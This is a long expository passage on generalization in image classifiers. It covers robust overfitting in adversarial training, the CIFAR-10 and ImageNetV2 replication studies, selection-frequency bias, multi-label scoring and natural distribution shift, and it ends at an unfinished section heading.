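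The formula does not apply to the training set. With 50,000 images it would give a margin of 0.6 points, but the memorizing classifier scores 100% on its training set and 10% on new images. The proof assumes that each image is an independent trial in which a fixed classifier succeeds with probability a. Training breaks this assumption because it uses the images to choose the classifier. Any given classifier is unlikely to score well above its true accuracy on a random sample, but training searches an enormous number of classifiers for one that does.

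One can allow for the search by adding up the probabilities of a misleading score over all M candidates, provided that the list of candidates is fixed in advance. The margin becomes

t = √(ln(2M/0.05) / (2n)).

For 1000 candidates and 10,000 images, the margin is still only 2.3 percentage points. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. For 50,000 training images, the formula then gives a margin of about 1,500 percentage points, which is useless. Large networks often do well on new data anyway, but a training score alone does not guarantee that they will. A test set similarly loses its guarantee when researchers keep choosing models by their scores on it, which is called adaptive overfitting.

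A classifier's expected loss on new data is at least as large as its expected training loss. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) shows this using two independent training sets, A and B. A classifier fitted to B has, on average, the same loss on A as on any new data. The classifier fitted to A has the lowest loss on A that any parameters can achieve, so its loss on A cannot be higher than that of the classifier fitted to B. The paper also shows that the gap between training loss and loss on new data in adversarial training equals the ordinary gap plus a further positive term, and it proposes a training loss that treats sampling error as an adversary.

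### Robust learning needs more samples

The gap between training and test accuracy can be much larger under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. They then analyzed a model simple enough for proofs to find out whether a better algorithm could close such a gap.

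In the Gaussian model, each example has d coordinates and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The +1 class is centred at θ, a vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know, and the −1 class is centred at −θ. An example is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, a single coordinate is mostly noise when d is large, and a classifier needs to combine many coordinates to identify the class reliably.

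- **Ordinary learning takes one example.** Multiply the example by its label to get a vector w, and classify new examples by the sign of their inner product with w. With high probability the error is at most 1%.
- **Robust learning takes about ε²√d examples** for l_infinity perturbations of size ε, once ε exceeds a threshold that shrinks as d grows. Averaging that many labelled examples (up to a constant factor, and for ε up to 1/4) again gives at most 1% error, now under attack.
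- **No algorithm can do much better.** If σ is a certain multiple of d^(1/4), θ is random and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected error of nearly 50% under attack.

A numerical example shows why robustness requires more samples. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1. If w comes from one example, its inner product with a new +1 example averages 10,000 and noise typically moves it by about 2,600, so the sign is almost always right.

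An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.25 will push each one in the direction that lowers the inner product. This lowers it by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. That sum would be 10,000 if w equaled θ, but the noise in w raises it to about 40,700. The attacker can thus lower the inner product by about 10,200, and the classifier gets about half of the new examples wrong. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in w and reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,400, so the classifier again gets nearly all new examples right. If the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), a hundredfold increase in d requires roughly ten times as many training examples.

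The lower bound holds for every algorithm because it depends only on what remains uncertain after seeing the training data. Given that data, the best estimate of the centre of the +1 class is a vector z, and the best estimate for the other class is −z. With few examples, all the coordinates of z are close to 0. If none is more than ε from 0, the attacker can subtract z from every new +1 example and add it to every new −1 example. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than chance. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose, so, as Schmidt and colleagues note, the bound also applies to a worst-case distribution shift that does not depend on the classifier.

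Robustness requires fewer examples for some other distributions. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. A single example is enough for robustness to any ε below 1 in this model if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values. Linear classifiers can't round, so they still need many more examples. The model resembles MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Adding a rounding layer reduced the number of MNIST images that a network needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

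They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. These experiments agree with the theory, although they do not show that photographs follow the √d rule.

### Robust overfitting

When data are scarce, training longer on the same images can do harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and tracked the network's accuracy under a ten-step attack throughout training. They reduced the learning rate (the size of the training steps) after 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and again after 150.

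Accuracy under attack on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. The network then kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test images, finishing at 48.6%. Rice and colleagues named this effect robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, including CIFAR-100. In ordinary training, the test loss usually keeps falling, so people tend to train for as long as they can.

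| Dataset | l_infinity limit | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

With l_2 perturbations, the drop from best to final accuracy ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 points on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the drop, and it reduced the best accuracy. Larger networks had higher best and final accuracy, but the drop remained.

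The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The best accuracies in the table come from choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on the test images, which should not be used to make that choice. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1000 training images and used the accuracy on those to decide when to stop. A smaller CIFAR-10 network then reached 53.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch.

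When stopped at its best epoch, the standard method reached 57.7% accuracy, above the 56.6% published for TRADES, which had seemed a clear advance on it. Both were tested with the same kind of attack on the same type of network. The TRADES figure also came from an early epoch, and in Rice and colleagues' own run the accuracy of TRADES fell to 49.4% by the end of training.

Early stopping worked better than any of the other usual remedies for overfitting used alone. Networks trained to the end with penalties on large weights, with parts of the training images blanked out, or with blends of pairs of images had final accuracies under attack between 44.8% and 51.2%. Accuracy under attack rose to 59.8% when Rice and colleagues combined early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

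A shortage of training data also limits certified robustness. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added between one and ten million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set for four types of network with exact certificates. In the best case, certified test accuracy at an l_infinity radius of 8/255 rose from 36.5% to 41.8%. Networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy tended to gain more. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the gain required no new photographs.

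Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which put all the probability on one class. Full confidence is the wrong target for perturbed versions of images close to the boundary between two classes, so a network that memorizes these targets memorizes errors. Adding a penalty on overconfident predictions largely removed robust overfitting in their tests.

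*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines features that classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "lorry" because lorries have wheels too. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on such shared features, which it needs on new images. To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how far pairs of classes draw on the same internal features when the network classifies adversarial examples. In a run of 200 epochs, this overlap grew until epoch 108, when accuracy under attack was highest, and had shrunk considerably by the end.

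Their account fits two other observations. Robust overfitting is mild for perturbations of 2/255 and more severe at 8/255, where shared features raise the loss more. It is also milder when the network learns from the graded predictions of another network, which can assign some probability to "lorry" when an image shows wheels. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with this method. But the network also memorizes training images during the same late epochs, as they acknowledge, so the measurements cannot separate the two causes.

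Most of the other explanations involve memorization. Li and Li prove that adversarial training leads a small two-layer network to memorize when the data have a particular artificial structure. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links both ordinary and robust overfitting to a sudden jump in the network's confidence on certain training patterns, and reports that hindering this memorization reduces both. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists work that explains the gap by the amount of data, the size of network that robustness requires, and the course of training, but does not settle on one explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping and averaging a network's weights over training as partial remedies.

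### Waiting for a natural error

In the test set attack of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits a single image, drawn at random from the natural distribution and left unchanged. An attacker who may submit many such images can keep trying until the classifier gets one wrong, without knowing anything about how it works.

A classifier with population accuracy a labels k independent images all correctly with probability a^k. If its error rate is 5%, an attacker who tries 14 images finds at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%, and trying 59 images raises the probability to 95%. If the error rate is 1%, the attacker needs 69 images for an even chance of finding an error. The adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues misclassifies about 13% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker needs five.

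Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker could try test images until the classifier gets one wrong. They give an informal example of a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users, presumably with no expertise in machine learning, posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. Because people post their successes, the pictures don't show how many tries it took.

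The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them are favourable to the attacker:

- The images must be independent draws from D. Sending the same photograph again, or the next frame of a video, adds little, because the classifier will probably give the same answer.
- Any error must do. If one particular wrong label accounts for a tenth of the errors, an attacker who needs that label has a 0.5% chance per try and needs 139 tries for an even chance.
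- The attacker must be free to continue. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user after the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier escapes the last constraint by testing images in private and submitting only one that fails.

An adversary who searches for errors may still find them in a model with a very low error rate. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial high-dimensional dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. Someone drawing inputs at random from that dataset would need at least 69 million tries for an even chance of finding an error.

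## Test sets rebuilt to match the originals

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years. Hoeffding's bound does not apply to scores from test sets reused in this way, so it cannot show how much adaptive overfitting has inflated them.

In principle the inflation could be large. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in two equally common classes, and a contestant submits 1000 lists of random guesses and learns the score of each. The scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, so the best is about 51.6%. The contestant then reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the 1000 lists on each image. The lists now average 50.4%, and the vote scores about 60% on the test set, though it would score only about 50% on new images.

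For 1000 classifiers fixed in advance, the earlier formula gave a margin of only 2.3 points. The contestant gains ten points because the final entry depends on the scores of all the earlier ones. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, gives this dependence as the reason much of the classical theory no longer applies.

Nobody tunes a real classifier this way, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured by experiment. The ideal experiment would use a second test set that the makers of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet had drawn at the same time as the first and kept hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set, so they repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could.

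### Collecting the new images

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and collected new images for the 25 most common nouns in each class, in the original proportions. These proportions matter because the images in a class can be less ordinary than its name suggests. The most common noun in the aeroplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber".

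One author acted as the original student labellers and picked about 9000 candidate images. Another acted as the supervising researcher and threw out unclear ones. They also removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images. The final test set had 2000 images.

For ImageNet, they searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all the original validation images. They started with pictures from the year after the original collection ended, and extended the period for classes that needed more. This gave 208,145 candidates, many of them unrelated to the search term. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

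ImageNet's makers had filtered their images in a similar way, but their exact thresholds are not public, and the workers had changed between 2010–2012 and 2018. Recht and colleagues therefore mixed some original validation images into every grid so that the same workers judged both old and new images. They sorted the old images of each class into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new images from the bins in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

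The resulting test set, usually called ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Their average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images. The researchers then reviewed every image and replaced incorrect ones and near-duplicates. This step raised accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop in accuracy from the original test set. They ran no classifiers on either new test set until it was complete.

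### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 images and 67 on the new ImageNet images. Every classifier was less accurate than on the original test set, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
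| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancels roughly five years of progress on the benchmark. Even the smallest drop in the table, where the best CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, is large for an attacker. Someone who submits random natural images needs 16 of them instead of 43 for an even chance of a mistake.

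The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, with both in percent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The CIFAR-10 line predicts a loss of about 8.5 points for a classifier with 93% accuracy on the original images and about 5 points for one with 98%. A network adversarially trained against l_infinity perturbations also fell almost exactly on this line. Later studies of distribution shift use similar lines as a baseline and call any accuracy above them effective robustness.

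### Three parts of the drop

Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts. Recht and colleagues split a classifier's drop in accuracy into three parts:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)].

- The **adaptivity gap**, acc(S) − acc(D), is the amount by which repeated use of the old test set has inflated the score.
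- The **distribution gap**, acc(D) − acc(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images.
- The **generalization gap**, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is the random error of the new test set. The name more often refers to the difference between training and population accuracy, which does not appear in this equation.

Sampling error is much too small to explain the drop. The classifiers existed before the new images, so the usual bounds apply. With 10,000 images, sampling error stays within two points even at 99.99% confidence.

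An adaptivity gap would lower the slopes, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images and should therefore have the most inflated scores. If half of every improvement on the old test set were inflation, a two-point gain there would yield only one point on new images, and the slope would be 0.5. The measured slopes are above 1, so later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did.

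This argument is evidence only against inflation that grows from model to model. If years of reusing the test set had inflated every score by the same eight points, the ranking and the slope would look the same. Recht and colleagues say that they cannot exclude such uniform inflation, and that testing for it probably requires a second sample from the original distribution.

As a partial test on CIFAR-10, they set aside a fifth of the training images, moved the old test images into the training set and trained again. Nobody had ranked models by their scores on the images set aside, so if such ranking had inflated the old test scores, accuracy should have been lower on these images. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five possible fifths, 93.6% on the original test images and 84.9% on the new ones. A similar test on ImageNet gave top-5 accuracies of about 92.6% on images set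 aside, 92.5% on the original validation images and 84.7% on the new ones. Both results make it unlikely that the old scores were inflated by a large constant amount, but they do not rule it out, because researchers also adjust their training settings to suit the training images, including the ones set aside.

None of these experiments shows that overfitting to the training set caused the drop. A network that has memorized its training images should do worse on all other images, and neither the old nor the new test images were supposed to be in the training set. Memorization can therefore lower both scores without creating a difference between them.

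Some of the old CIFAR-10 test images did have close relatives in the training set. Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-duplicates, 8% of the test set, on which most classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate. For a classifier with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy a on the other 92% of the images follows from

0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08 × 1.00,

which gives a of about 92.4%. The near-duplicates thus explain 0.6 points of a drop of eight or nine.

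Recht and colleagues also considered two explanations for why adaptive overfitting is so weak. Researchers may in effect limit how much they learn from the test set, as the algorithm in *The Ladder* is designed to do. Or the networks people train may be so similar that choosing between them offers little chance to overfit. Many of the CIFAR-10 networks did make the same mistakes, but the team found little evidence to favour either explanation.

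### Competitions and the lost MNIST digits

Some benchmarks have a second sample from the original distribution. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, originally had 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images, but its makers distributed only 10,000 of the test images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out how the makers had processed the source data and used this to reconstruct the other 50,000. Nobody had been able to tune a classifier on these digits during 25 years of work with MNIST.

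Tests on the recovered digits showed that published error rates were slightly off, but that the ranking of the classifiers was broadly reliable. Yadav and Bottou attribute the reliable ranking to comparing classifiers on the same digits. If a test set contains unusually hard digits, all the classifiers make more errors, so a comparison between two of them is more accurate than either score. The result is evidence against a large constant gap on MNIST. It is doubtful how far this applies beyond MNIST, since *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that the dataset is widely considered too easy for current research.

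Competitions on the platform Kaggle offer another check. During a contest, Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data and publishes the scores on a public leaderboard. It bases the final ranking on a private part. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes such private test sets as fresh and identically distributed, so a difference between the two scores reflects overfitting or chance rather than a distribution gap.

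The contests include clear cases of overfitting. In a Higgs boson detection competition with almost 2000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the largest average differences between public and private scores. Because it plots only those contests, it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) examined six contests in forecasting, which is a different task from classification, and unexpectedly found no substantial overfitting to validation data that contestants had used many times.

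The risk depends heavily on test-set size. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. For 10,000 candidates fixed in advance, the earlier formula gives a margin of 25 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may have held up so well partly because their test sets are large.

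### Easier and harder photographs

If the adaptivity gap is small, most of the drop has to come from the distribution gap. On CIFAR-10, the evidence for this comes mainly from ruling out other explanations. Recht and colleagues trained a network to tell old test images from new ones, and it was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. Any difference between the two sets must be hard for a network to detect or learn.

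ImageNet provides direct evidence. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only how they used selection frequency to choose images.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
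| Random choice among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Incorrect images were removed from all three sets, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks designed after AlexNet. A benchmark score thus depends as much on how strictly the annotators filtered the images as on several years of work on the classifiers.

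The new CIFAR-10 images do not seem to be harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the classifiers, about 5% of each test set (500 old images and 115 new ones), without knowing which set an image came from. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and the nine averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. With only 115 new images, each student's score on them is uncertain by eight or nine points.

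They also offer a simple model of why the points lie on a line. In this model, image i has a difficulty τ and classifier j has a skill s, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable z is at most s − τ, or equivalently that τ + z is at most s. Over the whole test set, τ + z is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is itself normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy α is therefore

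α = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), and so Φ⁻¹(α) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

Two test sets with parameters μ₁, σ₁ and μ₂, σ₂ give two such equations for the same skill s. Solving the first for s and substituting it into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(α₂) = u Φ⁻¹(α₁) + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Skill cancels out, so all classifiers lie on one line when their accuracies are plotted on the probit scale, which applies Φ⁻¹ to each accuracy. On ImageNet, a line fits better on this scale than on raw percentages, and it holds for original accuracies from 21% to 83%. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

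Suppose both test sets have σ = 1 and the new one is harder by 0.5 on average. Then u is 1 and v is −0.35. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the old images falls to 90%, and one with 80% falls to 69%. The better classifier loses fewer points although both face the same increase in difficulty, so the slope of new accuracy against old between the two, in percentage points, is about 1.4.

On the probit scale, the three CIFAR-10 classifiers in the earlier table all lose between 0.44 and 0.45, and the ImageNet classifiers lose 0.31 (AlexNet), 0.34 (ResNet-152) and 0.36 (PNASNet). A uniformly harder test set would produce similar drops and a slope of about 1.69 on CIFAR-10, so that slope is weak evidence that better classifiers are more robust. If adaptive overfitting were growing, later models should lose more on this scale as well. The CIFAR-10 figures show no sign of this. The slight rise on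 ImageNet is compatible with a small effect, but three models are not enough to establish one.

### Noise in the selection frequencies

Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new ImageNet images by selection frequency, so they did not expect the new ones to be much harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. The errors in this estimate average to zero for any given image, but not across images selected by their estimates.

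To see why, suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 50% would. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so assume that 90% of the old images are clear, but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. The probability that exactly eight out of ten workers select an image is 19.4% if it is clear and 4.4% if it is doubtful.

- **Old images.** The clear ones contribute 0.9 × 19.4% = 17.4% and the doubtful ones 0.1 × 4.4% = 0.4%. An old image with eight votes is therefore clear with a probability of about 98%, and its expected true frequency is 0.89.
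- **Flickr candidates.** The clear ones contribute 0.2 × 19.4% = 3.9% and the doubtful ones 0.8 × 4.4% = 3.5%. A candidate with eight votes is clear with a probability of only 52%, and its expected true frequency is 0.71.

Both images have an observed frequency of 0.8, so the matching treats them as equivalent, but the Flickr image is far more likely to be doubtful. More workers would reduce the error. If 32 out of 40 workers selected each image, the expected true frequencies would both be about 0.90.

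Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which true frequencies follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With n workers per image, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution, which has parameters α and β. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give 71% intended images and 29% unfiltered ones.

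This error can't be detected from the matched data, because the new images were chosen to have the right observed frequencies. Detecting it takes new judgments. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again and measured average frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new set was therefore 4.5 points behind, after being two points ahead in the first measurement. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the second study paid better and accepted only workers with a good record.

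To check that these changes were not responsible, they reanalyzed the data of Recht and colleagues. Matching with the judgments of five workers instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were the cause. In another test, they selected images using five workers' judgments, and the remaining workers' judgments of those images gave average frequencies two to three points lower.

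They then estimated what the drop would have been if the true frequencies had matched, in three ways:

- Reweighting the new images to match the old ones by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. With 40 workers, some noise remains, so this correction is incomplete.
- A standard statistical method called the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one worker left out at a time to see how it depends on their number, reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
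- Fitting smooth curves to the true frequencies, and to accuracy as a function of them, reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5 either way.

By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency explain 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The remaining 3.6 could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the image sets, or bias that the correction misses. For example, some workers select more images than others regardless of content, and the model does not account for this. The old images also went through two rounds of human filtering, years apart, while the new ones went through only one.

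The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. There is still no sign that later models overfit more, but their apparent advantage disappears. Recht and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. Their own comparison of three test sets had already shown how much accuracy depends on selection frequency, so the two papers disagree more about whether the new test set matched the original than about the classifiers.

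The correction should only partly reassure anyone who deploys a classifier. It explains why the new images are harder, but the classifiers still got images wrong when most workers had recognised the objects in them. An attacker looking for natural images that cause errors could start with correctly labelled photographs that a fifth of annotators would not select as matching their label.

### Several correct labels, and training on web data

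Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct. ImageNet gives each image one label, but a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that top-1 accuracy is much lower on images with several objects, and that the difference almost disappears if the label of any object in the image counts as correct.

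*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) examines how much single-label scoring contributes to the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. All 315 networks tested lost between 6 and 14 points in top-1 accuracy. When any valid label counted as correct, the losses ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. On a third measure, which requires networks to predict all the valid labels and gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels, the losses were between 0 and 6 points. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop results largely from single-label scoring, though most networks still did somewhat worse on the new images than on original images with the same number of labels.

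Their argument depends on the new test set having many more images with several valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% in the old one. But the labels for the old images came from a project called ReaL, while those for the new images came from a different project, described in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Estimates for the old images vary widely with the method. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites one project that found several valid labels on about 20% of the old images and another that found several on 40% to 60% of a sample.

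Shankar and colleagues, whose counts Anzaku and colleagues cite, labelled 1000 images from each test set and found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new. That difference of about four points is much too small to support the argument. Anzaku and colleagues reply that they used the complete test sets rather than samples, and that it is unclear which version of the new test set Shankar and colleagues used. Labelling the new images more generously would still narrow the accuracy gap by itself, since it gives a classifier more ways to be right.

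Some of the 315 networks learned, directly or through another network, from billions of web images. All of them lost at least 6 points in top-1 accuracy, so web data did not remove the drop. Web data also does not appear to be necessary for a small loss under the more lenient scoring, which counts any valid label as correct. The ten networks best at recognising several objects all lost less than one point under that scoring, and several of them had trained only on ImageNet. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks with training sets of one million to 3.6 billion images and found an average drop of 10.4 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2.

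Training on web data makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Recht and colleagues could check their new images against one known training set, but a training set of billions of web images may contain old test images, new ones or both, because nearly all the test images were on Flickr. Overlap with the old images would exaggerate the drop in accuracy, and overlap with the new ones would hide part of it.

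The formula for near-duplicates implies that if a network scores 88% and has already seen 5% of the test images, all of which it gets right, its accuracy on the rest is 87.4%. If it has seen 20%, that figure falls to 85%. Overlap with the old test set would therefore have to be extensive to explain a ten-point drop by itself. The averages in both studies include any images that a network had already seen, so they cannot be used to measure the overlap.

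## Accuracy under natural distribution shift

Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers' accuracy was still about 12 percentage points lower on it. The images a classifier receives in use vary with its users' locations and cameras and with the season, and nobody selects them to match the original dataset.

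### What can change in a distribution

The probability of an image x together with its label y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Researchers name the types of shift after the factor that changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes, but a given image would still get the same label. For a network that identifies animals in photographs from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras), this happens when a trap is set up in a new place. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes one such wildlife dataset, iWildCam, whose cameras differ markedly in angle, lighting and background.

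Under label shift, the class proportions P(y) change while each class looks as it did before. Suppose a network classifies 90% of deer and 60% of foxes correctly. If 80% of the photographs show deer and the rest show foxes, its accuracy is 84%. If the deer move away in winter and their share falls to 20%, its accuracy drops to 66%. The best guess for an ambiguous picture also changes, since a brown blur is now more likely to be a fox.

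The meaning of a label can also change, which alters P(y | x) directly. Robustness to changes in the image does not help with this. If zoologists split one species of deer into two, a photograph that was correctly labelled last year has a different correct label this year.

Real shifts usually mix these types, but the image benchmarks mostly hold the labels constant. People have checked the labels in the new test sets, and careful comparisons use only the classes that the old and new sets share. The accuracy drops therefore come mainly from changes in how the images look.

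### Corrupted copies and newly collected images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and heavy JPEG compression to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. This takes little work, and the original labels still apply, but the set contains only changes that somebody thought of and could program.

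Natural test sets need new images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives the image and class counts for the first four in this table.

| Test set | Contents | How the makers chose the images |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Crowd workers photographed objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints |
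| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys) of 200 ImageNet classes | People collected depictions other than ordinary photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1000 classes | People collected drawings of each class |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes | The makers downloaded labelled photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 network got wrong |
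| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | 1,109 and 2,530 video frames, each with neighbouring frames | People confirmed that the neighbouring frames look alike |

Taori and colleagues describe only one natural dataset in their study, ImageNet-A, as filtered by a classifier. For the video datasets, the frame that decides the score can depend on the classifier being tested. One score uses only the central frame, while a stricter one counts an error if the classifier fails on any of up to 20 similar frames around it.

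ImageNet-A was filtered to keep photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images, and less accurate networks score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% with 200 classes). Above 76%, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of the set's difficulty is therefore specific to networks of ResNet-50's generation and training, so its scores don't measure how often natural photographs cause errors. The scores are still useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve by testing photographs on a private copy of one network, because the chosen images also fooled nearly all the weaker networks.

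### Accuracy above the line

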